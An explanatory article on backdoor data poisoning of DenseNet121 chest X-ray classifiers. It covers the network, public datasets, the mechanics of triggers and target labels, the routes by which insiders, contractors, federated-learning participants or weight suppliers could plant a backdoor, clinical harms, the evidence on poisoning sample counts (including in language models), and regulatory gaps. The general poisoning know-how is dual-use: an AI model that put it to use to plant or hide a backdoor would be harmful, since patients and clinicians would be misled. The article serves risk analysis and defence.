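# Backdoor poisoning of chest X-ray classifiers built on DenseNet121

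## How DenseNet121 classifies a chest X-ray and what a backdoor is

DenseNet121 is a convolutional neural network, a type of image classifier that slides small grids of learned weights across a picture to detect patterns. It has 121 layers and about seven million weights. Its designers built it in 2016 to classify everyday photographs, and since 2017 researchers have used it widely to label diseases on chest X-rays. For each X-ray, it outputs a separate probability for each condition, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The network learns from labelled images, and someone who can alter part of this training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen output whenever an image contains a particular mark or change, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not expose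 the backdoor.

### From radiograph to probabilities

A chest radiograph typically measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017, *ChestX-ray8*). The usual DenseNet121 set-up shrinks it to 224 by 224, which leaves less than one percent of the pixels. The network expects three colour channels, so the software copies the grey image into all three and rescales its brightness.

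The first layer applies 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, and moves them across the image two pixels at a time. Each filter produces a feature map (or channel), a 112 by 112 grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which reduces each map to 56 by 56.

After that come four dense blocks, the part that gives the network its name. In an older design, the ResNet, each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, replaced the sum with concatenation: a layer's new maps go on top of the stack of existing ones, and the next layer receives the whole stack. If x₀ is the input to a block and H is the operation that a layer performs, the output of layer ℓ is

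x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x₀, x₁, …, x_(ℓ−1)])

where the square brackets mean stacking. Nothing that an early layer computes gets overwritten, and every later layer in the block can use it directly.

Each layer in a DenseNet121 dense block adds 32 maps, a number called the growth rate. A layer may receive hundreds of maps. The last layer of the third block, for instance, receives 256 + 23 × 32 = 992. To reduce computation, each layer uses two convolutions. A 1 by 1 convolution first condenses the input to 128 maps, and a 3 by 3 convolution then produces the 32 new maps from those.

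To keep the stack of maps from growing too large, a transition layer between blocks halves the number of maps with another 1 by 1 convolution, then halves their height and width by averaging.

| Stage | Layers with weights | Map size on leaving | Channels on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Max pooling | 0 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Dense block 1 (6 pairs) | 12 | 56 × 56 | 64 + 6 × 32 = 256 |
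| Transition 1 | 1 | 28 × 28 | 128 |
| Dense block 2 (12 pairs) | 24 | 28 × 28 | 128 + 12 × 32 = 512 |
| Transition 2 | 1 | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Dense block 3 (24 pairs) | 48 | 14 × 14 | 256 + 24 × 32 = 1,024 |
| Transition 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 512 |
| Dense block 4 (16 pairs) | 32 | 7 × 7 | 512 + 16 × 32 = 1,024 |
| Global average pooling | 0 | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Output layer | 1 | – | one per finding |

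The second column adds up to 121: one opening convolution, two for each of the 58 pairs, three transitions and one output layer.

Global average pooling replaces each of the final 1,024 maps with the mean of its 49 cells, reducing the radiograph to a list of 1,024 numbers. These numbers, like the outputs of earlier layers, are called activations. Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026) object in *C2A* that averaging dilutes a small finding, such as a lung nodule, with the healthy tissue around it. A small pattern can still substantially affect the mean if the response to it is strong enough. For example, a map with a value of 49 in one cell and zero in the other 48 has the same mean as a map with a value of 1 in every cell.

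For each finding, the output layer multiplies the 1,024 activations by that finding's weights, then adds the products and a constant to get a score z, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a probability. A z of 0 becomes 0.5, a z of 2 becomes 0.88, and a z of −3 becomes 0.05. The model scores each finding separately, so any number of them may be present, which is known as multi-label classification. The original network for photographs used softmax instead, which forces the probabilities of all categories to sum to one. That would make no sense for a patient who has both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

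### Training

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, set the pattern for training DenseNet121 on chest X-rays. Their version for 14 findings minimises a sum of binary cross-entropy terms, one per finding:

L = Σ_c [ −y_c log p_c − (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ]

Here y_c is 1 if the image's label lists finding c and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the predicted probability of that finding. For each finding, one of the two terms is zero.

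For example, a radiograph might be labeled positive for effusion (fluid around the lung) and negative for pneumonia and hernia, and the network might output 0.9, 0.2 and 0.01 for the three findings. The losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.01, or 0.34 in total. If someone changes the effusion label to negative and leaves the image alone, the effusion loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30, because the formula does not check whether a label is true. The slope of each term with respect to z is p − y, so the slope for effusion goes from −0.1 to +0.9. In the next training step, the effusion term therefore pushes the weights in the opposite direction, nine times as hard.

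Rajpurkar and colleagues built CheXNet from a DenseNet121 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They replaced its last layer, then trained all the layers together on radiographs, 16 images at a time, with random mirror-flipping. They cut the learning rate tenfold whenever the loss on a separate validation set stopped falling, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. With 14 outputs, the new last layer has 1,024 × 14 weights and 14 constants, or 14,350 parameters in total. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) reports 6,968,206 parameters for the whole network. So about 99.8 percent of the parameters start with values learned from photographs, and the 14 findings share all of them.

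### AUROC

Researchers mostly evaluate these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose three patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four without it get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The score of 0.9 is higher than all four scores in the second group, 0.6 is higher than three of them, and 0.3 is higher than two. The patient with pneumonia therefore has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. For a model with 14 outputs, papers usually report the plain average of the 14 AUROCs.

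AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold that separates "present" from "absent", so a model can rank well and still make poor yes-or-no calls. Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification*, trained a copy of CheXNet that reached a mean AUROC of 0.79 but a mean F1 score of 0.08. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). The copy called a finding present only when its predicted probability was above 0.5, which seldom happened for rare diseases. Strick and colleagues thought this threshold was probably too high.

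### Three public datasets

Most of the work on DenseNet121 and chest X-rays, including the work on backdoors, draws on a few large public collections.

ChestX-ray14 comes from the US National Institutes of Health. Its first release, ChestX-ray8, had 108,948 frontal images and eight findings. The extended version has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and 14 findings. Wang and colleagues labelled the images by running language-processing software over the written reports, rather than having a radiologist label each image. The software searched for disease names and used grammatical rules to discard negated mentions ("clear of pneumothorax") and uncertain ones. On a separate set of reports annotated by people, it had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.91. These scores measure how well the software read reports, not whether a finding is visible in the image. The labels are also very uneven.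 Strick and colleagues counted 60,361 images (54 percent) with no finding.

The CheXpert dataset contains 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) also extracted the labels from reports, but they kept "uncertain" as a third value beside positive and negative. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air, uncertain labels outnumbered positive ones by almost two to one. They tried four network designs, got the best results from DenseNet121, and then used it throughout. They gave it images of 320 by 320 pixels, which the architecture can accept because the averaging at the end works on a grid of any size.

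The third collection, MIMIC-CXR, comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It contains 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 people, according to *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025). Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe a labelled version in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*.

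ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert each have 14 labels, but only seven match. For example, CheXpert includes fractures and support devices such as tubes, while ChestX-ray14 includes hernia and emphysema. Mean AUROCs on the two datasets are therefore averages over different sets of labels.

### CheXNet and its claim

CheXNet made DenseNet121 the standard choice for chest X-rays, largely because of the claim in its subtitle, "radiologist-level pneumonia detection". To test this claim, four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and a version of CheXNet trained on pneumonia alone independently labelled 420 images from ChestX-ray14. There was no outside ground truth, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist and CheXNet by average F1 against the other four sets of labels. Each radiologist's score therefore depended partly on agreement with CheXNet, which supplied one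 of the four sets.

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than the model. Neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view of the chest, which a radiologist may have in practice. The extended version also beat the best published AUROC on all 14 findings, with scores from 0.73 for infiltration to 0.94 for emphysema and a mean of 0.841.

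Later work, some of it by the same group, weakened the claim of superiority over radiologists on pneumonia. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a successor, CheXNeXt, which averaged the outputs of ten DenseNet121 networks. This time three specialist chest radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote, and nine other radiologists were compared with the model. On pneumonia the model had an AUROC of 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, a gap well within the statistical uncertainty. Over all 14 findings the model was better on one, worse on three and statistically indistinguishable on ten. That is still a good result for a program that read 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists needed four hours on average.

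Emphysema was among the three findings where the model did worse. CheXNet had scored 0.937 on it against labels mined from reports, while CheXNeXt scored 0.704 against the specialists' reading. The two tests used different images, so the labels may not account for the whole drop, but they probably contributed to it. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) also examined the accuracy of such labels, through a visual check of ChestX-ray14 and one other public collection. It warned that a disconnect between how such data are made and how they are later used could limit their value.

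Strick and colleagues point out that the comparison with radiologists is also impossible to repeat, because the expert labels for the 420 images never became public. Their copy of CheXNet beat the published AUROC on only 2 of the 14 findings. An improved version, still a DenseNet121, used a different loss function and training settings and reached a mean AUROC of 0.85.

### DenseNet121 in 2026

DenseNet121 is small and old by 2026 standards, but people still use it widely. One reason is that trained copies are free. *TorchXRayVision* (Cohen, Viviano and colleagues, 2022) describes an open software library of chest X-ray datasets and ready-made models. Most of the models are DenseNet121s, with separate sets of weights for ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and other collections. Another set, *densenet121-res224-all*, was trained on several of these collections together. It is a 28.4-megabyte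 download, smaller than many single radiology scans.

Each of these models has 18 outputs, which cover findings from several collections. If a training collection had no labels for a finding, the output for that finding is meaningless, and the TorchXRayVision package page warns that it "will predict randomly". The library also addresses the threshold problem that spoiled the F1 scores above. For each finding, it uses held-out data to choose the cut-off that best separates positive from negative cases, then rescales the outputs so that this cut-off becomes 0.5. If the best cut-off is 0.1, a raw output of 0.1 becomes 0.5 and one of 0.55 becomes 0.75. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. An earlier version of the paper, *TorchXRayVision* (2021), is marked "not for medical use" on its first page.

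Researchers use the weights as starting points for other tasks. *Diagnosing COVID-19 Severity from Chest X-Ray Images Using ViT and CNN Architectures* (2025) took seven sets of them and trained only new final classification layers to grade how ill a patient was. Others build new methods on the architecture itself. Gogineni and colleagues, who objected to the averaging step, kept DenseNet121 with ImageNet weights and replaced only what comes after it. Their model's mean AUROC on five CheXpert findings was 0.895.

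DenseNet121's main competitors are chest X-ray foundation models, large models that learn from hundreds of thousands of radiographs before being adapted to a particular task. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*. They used the official split of ChestX-ray14, with 25,596 test images from patients who do not appear in the training data. DenseNet121 was the best of the five ImageNet-trained networks they tested, scoring 0.805 to 0.809 over three training runs with the same settings. EVA-X-S, a foundation model trained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays, scored 0.828. By the definition above, EVA-X-S ranks the sick patient above the healthy one in about two more pairs out of every hundred. It was also faster, taking 0.23 milliseconds per image compared with 0.40 for DenseNet121, even though it has 22 million parameters and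 DenseNet121 has 7 million.

EVA-X-S's lead over DenseNet121 depends on the training settings. When Seelaboyina and Khan trained EVA-X-S with the settings they had chosen for the older networks, its score fell to 0.798, below DenseNet121's 0.808 with the same settings. The two models also differ in architecture, so pretraining on X-rays may not explain the whole gap.

The foundation model's 0.828 is only roughly comparable with CheXNet's 0.841 and the 0.85 of Strick and colleagues, because those two studies each split the data in their own way, and a different set of test patients can easily move the average by a few hundredths. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025), in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*, report 0.901 on effusion in ChestX-ray14 for two other foundation models. They tested on equal numbers of positive and negative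 images and did not include DenseNet121, so their figures do not help show how it compares.

For ordinary images, then, a DenseNet121 with a mean AUROC of about 0.81 on the official ChestX-ray14 test is performing as it should.

### What a backdoor is

Suppose a group of hospitals trains DenseNet121 on 100,000 radiographs. An attacker with access to the training files picks 1,000 images of patients without pneumothorax, a condition in which air escapes into the chest and can make the lung collapse. The attacker adds the same small white square to a corner of each image and changes the pneumothorax label from 0 to 1. The square is the trigger, and pneumothorax is the target label, the finding the attacker wants the model to report. The poisoning rate, the share of training images the attacker has altered, is 1 percent.

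The lungs in the 1,000 altered images give the network no reason to predict pneumothorax, so the loss on those images stays high until the network learns another feature that predicts the label. The white square is the only feature they all share. The other 99,000 images contain no square, so learning to associate it with pneumothorax doesn't make the network's predictions on them worse.

The hospitals now test the model on new radiographs, none of which has a square in the corner. The AUROC on these images, which measures the model's clean performance, is at its usual value. To see the backdoor, they would need to add the square to test images that show no pneumothorax and count how often the model reports one anyway. If it does so on 450 of 500 images, the attack success rate is 90 percent. A broken model that reported pneumothorax on every image would get 100 percent, so an attack success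 rate means little without the clean performance.

Because each finding has its own output, the trigger may leave the model's scores for the other findings mostly unchanged. An attacker could instead choose "no finding" as the target label to make the model miss disease.

The attacker in the example changed both images and labels. In clean-label poisoning, the altered images keep their correct labels, so the attacker would add the square only to X-rays of patients who really have a pneumothorax. Anyone who checked those labels against the lungs would find no errors. This attack is harder because the network can already predict the label from signs of the disease, so learning the square does less to reduce its training error.

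A backdoor is one possible result of data poisoning, which is any alteration of training images or labels intended to change what the trained model does. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant only to make the model worse. If the same person had switched thousands of labels at random, the model would have made more mistakes across all patients, and a drop in AUROC on the hospitals' own test images could have revealed the damage.

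Adversarial examples are a different kind of attack that leaves the training data and the model unchanged. The attacker calculates small changes to an input image, often too faint to notice, that are meant to push an honestly trained model toward a wrong answer. This requires some knowledge of how the model responds and, in the usual form of the attack, a new calculation for each image. With a backdoor, the attacker does the preparation before or during training, and afterwards anyone who can put the white square on a radiograph can trigger it without any calculation.

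## Who could poison a clinical imaging model and what harm would follow

The white-square attack needs access at two times. Someone has to influence what the network learns before or during training, and the square has to be on a patient's X-ray when the finished model reads it months or years later. People who can do one of these things often can't do the other.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, examined who has such access in health care. They drew on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on systems ranging from X-ray classifiers to software that schedules operating rooms. The main attacker in these scenarios is an insider with an ordinary job, such as a radiology technician or a research coordinator, who can add or alter training data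 but can't tamper with the model's code, the computers that train it or the software that runs it in the clinic.

### Ways into the training process

To alter the original ChestX-ray14 dataset, an attacker would have to work for the institution that publishes it or break into its servers. Secondary copies are an easier target. Researchers share resized images and reorganised label files, and anyone can download the dataset and alter it before posting such a copy. Anyone with write access to a laboratory's shared drive can also alter the copy stored there.

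Outsiders have less opportunity to poison MIMIC-CXR than a language model's training data, because posting an image on a website does not add it to the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that language model developers collect text from the public web, where an outsider can plant it.

Labels in the large public collections come from radiologists' reports, so a different group of people can change them without opening the images. This group includes the radiologists who write the reports, the staff who edit them and whoever maintains the labelling software. Altering one rule in that software could change thousands of labels.

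Wrong labels alone don't create a backdoor, because the images also need a trigger. Someone who controls only the text must either work with a person who can mark the images or use a trigger that some images already contain, such as the lettering one hospital puts on its films.

Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on medical records in which an attacker pays 200 to 500 people $100 to $400 each to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. AI transcription software enters the false symptoms into their records, and the health system later trains on them. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario their lowest confidence rating and know of no precedent. It would be of little use against an X-ray classifier because scripted symptoms don't change the X-ray image.

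An attacker can poison a model through a hospital's PACS, the archive that stores and distributes its scans, if someone retrains the model on those scans. In one scenario, an insider with PACS access adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million used to retrain a pneumonia classifier, which then misses pneumonia in certain demographic groups. Technicians who take and upload X-rays have some of the necessary access, as do data analysts and research coordinators who assemble training images. An attacker would also need to get false labels into the training set, which may mean altering reports as well as images.

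An attacker can't use this route if the hospital uses a finished product that its maker never retrains on local scans. In the United States, though, retraining after approval has become easier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer describe planned updates in a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. A hospital that builds its own model still faces the risk, because its staff supply the data.

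Outsourced training gives an attacker much more power. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced this type of backdoor attack, describes a customer who specifies a network and has a contractor train it. The contractor can add images, change labels, adjust the training settings or edit the weights directly. The customer checks only whether the returned model is accurate enough on a private validation set.

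Gu and colleagues showed that testing a model on ordinary images can miss a backdoor. They trained a traffic-sign detector to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it had a yellow square on it, and the detector did so on 90.3 percent of the altered stop signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a version trained without the backdoor. The experiment used photographs of roads rather than medical scans, but a hospital that sends its X-rays to a contractor and tests the returned model only on ordinary images could miss a backdoor in the same way.

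Federated learning is meant to let hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends the resulting changes in the weights to a coordinator, who usually combines them in a weighted average:

w_new = w_old + Σ_k (n_k / N) Δ_k

Here Δ_k is the change from hospital k, n_k is its number of images and N is the total. If 50 hospitals have 20,000 images each, every hospital contributes 2 percent of the combined change. Abtahi and colleagues suppose that one of them has 250 poisoned images, which is 1.25 percent of its own data but 0.025 percent of the consortium's million images.

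An insider who can alter one hospital's files could attempt this. Someone who controls the hospital's training computer could leave the images unchanged and alter the update Δ_k directly. For DenseNet121, the coordinator receives about seven million numbers from each hospital and has no images to compare them with. Some coordinators replace the plain average with Byzantine-robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates. Abtahi and colleagues recommend it as the main defence for federated learning, but judge it inadequate against an attacker who keeps the poisoned updates within the normal range.

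The remaining entry point is a file of pretrained weights. The attacker may be the person who trained the model, an employee of the supplier, or someone who can replace the file on a download site. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions. They assume that the backdoor would survive each institution's further training, but whether it does depends on how much of the network the institution retrains.

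### Getting the trigger onto a patient's X-ray

A planted backdoor takes effect only when the trigger appears in an image. If the trigger is an artificial mark, someone has to add it to the X-ray of each patient the attacker wants to affect, before the model reads the image. A technician could add it while taking the X-ray. Someone with permission to change files in the PACS could add it digitally, as could an intruder on the network between the scanner and the archive.

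The trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. The equivalent for a chest X-ray would be a wearable object dense enough to show up on the film.

This requirement limits the threat considerably. A remote attacker who has poisoned a public dataset may have no way to mark X-rays in any hospital that uses the resulting model. The attack can also spread to new patients only as fast as someone can mark their images. A person who can edit scans in the PACS has simpler options, such as swapping two patients' images. A backdoor is more attractive than a swap mainly because the X-ray still shows the right patient and the mark may look harmless.

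If the trigger is something that X-rays already contain, nobody has to alter the image at the time of reading, and the backdoor affects every patient whose X-ray contains it. The trigger could be a pacemaker, the label from a portable X-ray machine or a pattern associated with a group of patients. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from medical images, even though radiologists can't.

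Such a backdoor is harder to plant, however, because clean training images also contain the feature, with correct labels. If the network can't distinguish among a set of images, and a share q of them are labeled positive, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network assigns all of them the probability p = q. For images with the white square, q is 1 (or 0, if the attacker wants false negatives), because only poisoned images contain the square.

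Suppose a million training images include 100,000 from one group of patients, of whom 1,000 have lung cancer. An attacker changes the label to negative on 250 of those 1,000. The other 750 still have correct labels, so the best prediction for cancers in this group is about 0.75, and the model would still report cancer at a threshold of 0.5. If the group had only 300 cancers, the same 250 changes would lower the best prediction to about 0.17, and the model would miss most of them. The attack's success therefore depends on the share of the relevant cases that the attacker can change. A few hundred images might be enough to hide a rare disease in a small group, but would be far too few if the disease were common and the group large.

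Abtahi and colleagues open their paper with an example in which about 250 poisoned images out of a million make a model miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The experiments they rely on do not establish that so few would be enough. In the digit-recognition tests of Gu and colleagues, for instance, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in a corner that was always dark in the clean images, so no clean image showed the trigger with a correct label.

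Using a natural feature as the trigger also makes the backdoor easier to find. The hospital's ordinary test images will include X-rays that show pacemakers or come from portable machines, so anyone who breaks the results down by the right feature can see the errors.

### Motives

An artificial trigger suits financial fraud because the person who gains may also handle the images. A clinic that wants to bill for unnecessary treatment takes its own X-rays and can add the trigger to as many as it likes. It would want a false alarm, so that the insurer's software appears to confirm the diagnosis. Influencing the insurer's model would be harder, because the clinic could do so only if its images went into the training data. An insurer might instead want the model to miss disease. Abtahi and colleagues include insurers seeking to reduce payouts among the possible attackers in their fake-patient scenario.

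Companies might also poison a classifier to help win product approval. A company testing a pneumonia drug could benefit if software read the follow-up X-rays and reported clear lungs in treated patients. The company would need to influence the software's training and add the trigger to those patients' X-rays. The maker of a classifier could similarly improve its own test results by putting the trigger on difficult test cases. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA stresses the value of keeping test data away from the model's developers, which would make this harder.

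A saboteur, such as a rival company, a hostile state or an angry employee, may want a hospital's system to fail, or to fail for patients of a certain background. This doesn't require control over individual diagnoses. An artificial trigger is inconvenient because someone has to keep adding it to the images. Using a natural feature as the trigger would do more damage with less effort after training. A saboteur who doesn't mind being noticed could instead scramble labels at random.

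### False alarms and missed findings

The harm depends on which way the model errs and how the hospital uses its output. If the model falsely reports a pneumothorax, a radiologist who looks at the X-ray will usually find no collapsed lung and dismiss the alert, after losing some time and perhaps ordering another scan. The danger is greater if a doctor acts before the radiologist has looked, for example at night in an emergency department. Treatment can involve pushing a tube through the chest wall, a serious procedure to perform on someone with healthy lungs.

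A missed pneumothorax is usually worse, and the harm again depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the radiologist reads every X-ray and uses the model as a second opinion, the patient loses only the second opinion. If the model puts urgent cases first in the queue, the radiologist still reads the X-ray, but possibly hours late. If the hospital lets the model clear normal X-rays without review, the X-ray may go unread.

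A backdoor can cause harm even when the model only provides a second opinion. Suppose radiologists working alone would find 90 of 100 small pneumothoraces, and an unpoisoned model would alert them to 6 of the other 10. A backdoor that suppresses the alert for all 100 patients would lead to six more missed diagnoses. The number would be higher if the radiologists have come to rely on the model and search less carefully when it reports nothing.

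Some findings are also easier to check than others. A large pneumothorax or a lung half full of fluid is hard to overlook. Pneumonia is often ambiguous (the four radiologists in the CheXNet study had low agreement on it), so a reviewer has less reason to overrule the model when it is wrong. A small nodule behind a rib is easy to miss if the model doesn't flag it.

A radiologist can correct an error caused by a backdoor without discovering the backdoor. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a finding, and a model detects 80 percent of those cases but gives false alarms for 10 percent of patients without it. Among 10,000 patients, the model will raise 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. A few more false alarms caused by a trigger look just like the rest. The trigger may not seem suspicious either, because chest X-rays routinely show letters, metal markers and wires.

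Missed findings are even harder to notice, because the model gives no alert to question. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on their expert judgement, that discovering a backdoor would commonly take 6 to 12 months and could take years. No one has measured how long it takes in clinical use.

### The claim that 100 to 500 images are enough

The best-known claim in Abtahi and colleagues' paper is that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned samples, however large the training set. If this is true, adding clean data would offer no protection. The claim covers language models, image classifiers and other systems, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

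Most of the support for the 100-to-500 range comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. With 250 documents it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. With 100 documents the attack failed, so this experiment doesn't support the lower end of the range.

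Abtahi and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers such as DenseNet use 100 to 500 poisoned images in datasets of 10,000 to one million, with success rates of 70 to 95 percent. They cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* for these figures and for the statement that a network trained on 10,000 images and one trained on a million both need about 200 to 400 poisoned images. The experiments in the 2017 version can't support that comparison. Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and 8,612 traffic-sign images, and neither of their networks was a DenseNet. In the digit experiment, they reported success when poisoned images made up 10 percent of the training set, which would be more than 11,000 images in ChestX-ray14.

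In the entry for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, Abtahi and colleagues attribute the model to a 2018 paper, but researchers introduced it in 2020.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) provides better evidence from images. Contrastive models learn which items belong together, such as a photograph and its caption. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set had 50,000 examples or three million. With 75, it stayed effective until the training set reached a million examples, then weakened. Dataset size can therefore matter when the attacker has few poisoned examples.

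| Experiment | Type of model | Poisoned examples | Size of training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Language | 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Language | 100 | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Failed |
| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* | Contrastive, with images | 300 | 50,000 to 3 million | Worked about equally well |
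| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* | Contrastive, with images | 75 | 50,000 to 3 million | Weakened above 1 million |
| Gu and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 10 percent of the set | One dataset | Worked |

Abtahi and colleagues explain why the number of poisoned images needed stays constant by counting how often the network sees them. If training goes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned images give the network 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the trigger, regardless of how many clean images there are. This is plausible for an artificial mark, because no clean image shows the mark with a correct label. But training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned language models on clean text alone, the attack gradually became less reliable.

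What happens with many millions of images is less relevant to chest X-rays, because the three public datasets described earlier range from about 112,000 to 377,000 images. In these datasets, 250 images would be 0.22 percent of the smallest and 0.07 percent of the largest. These sizes are well within the range where 300 examples worked on contrastive models. It is reasonable to expect that a few hundred images with a distinctive mark could be enough for a chest X-ray classifier too, but the studies behind the claim don't establish it, because none of them varied the size of a medical imaging dataset while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

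Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in the eight scenarios more cautiously than their headline claim suggests. None is rated "high", which requires direct support from health-care experiments. Five, including the PACS attack, are rated "medium", which means that the support comes from related fields, and the other three are rated "low".

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a backdoor planted in an imaging model used on patients. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that the paper's scenarios are hypothetical and that he was not suggesting such attacks are happening now. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since hospitals rarely test for backdoors and the effects of a successful one would look like ordinary diagnostic errors. It also means that nobody can use past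 events to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Whether approval would catch a backdoor

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance lists data poisoning among the risks to AI-enabled devices and mentions backdoors that an attacker embeds during training. It asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model. At a minimum, this testing should include fuzz testing, which feeds malformed input to the software to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system. A backdoored model could pass both, because they are designed to find weaknesses in the surrounding software, and an X-ray with a small white square as the trigger is still a valid image.

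The FDA also wants manufacturers to validate a model on independent data, such as X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, but those X-rays wouldn't contain an artificial trigger either.

The agency's advice on subgroups is more useful against a natural trigger. The agency recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and imaging equipment, which could reveal a model that fails on one manufacturer's machines. These results would not reveal a failure tied to a feature that nobody thought to examine, or to one hospital's markings if the test data came from elsewhere.

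The FDA also suggests several protections against poisoning, including cryptographic hashes and checks for unusual data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing hashes can reveal tampering with a dataset after its publisher recorded the hashes, but not earlier poisoning of the images.

Another suggested defense against threats involving forged data is secure multi-party computation, which lets several institutions train a model without showing each other their data. This protects patients' privacy, but one institution could still supply poisoned images, and the others would be unable to inspect them.

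Manufacturers may monitor a device's performance after approval, but FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the usual route for imaging software. A rare trigger would also be hard to detect through monitoring. If it caused ten errors among 20,000 X-rays in a month, the overall error rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points.

The 2025 document is still a draft, and its recommendations won't be legally binding even when it is final. FDA put it on the lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal year 2026. In October 2026, the agency made finishing it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA's more general *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is already final, but it is also nonbinding. The agency issued it in February 2026 to replace a June 2025 version.

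FDA reviewers may ask for more than the documents require. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, describes a sharp increase in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Some of the questions concerned products that never connect to the internet. Such questions make sense for poisoning, which can happen long before anyone installs the device.

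In the preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) concluded that regulatory approval focuses on overall accuracy and doesn't require tests that imitate an attacker. In the journal version, they said the European Union's AI Act also lacks specific requirements for testing medical devices this way. Their criticism leaves out Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison their training data or the pretrained components they use. Medical AI counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test for backdoors, so much will depend on what those assessors accept as adequate.

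The Act as passed in 2024 applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028.

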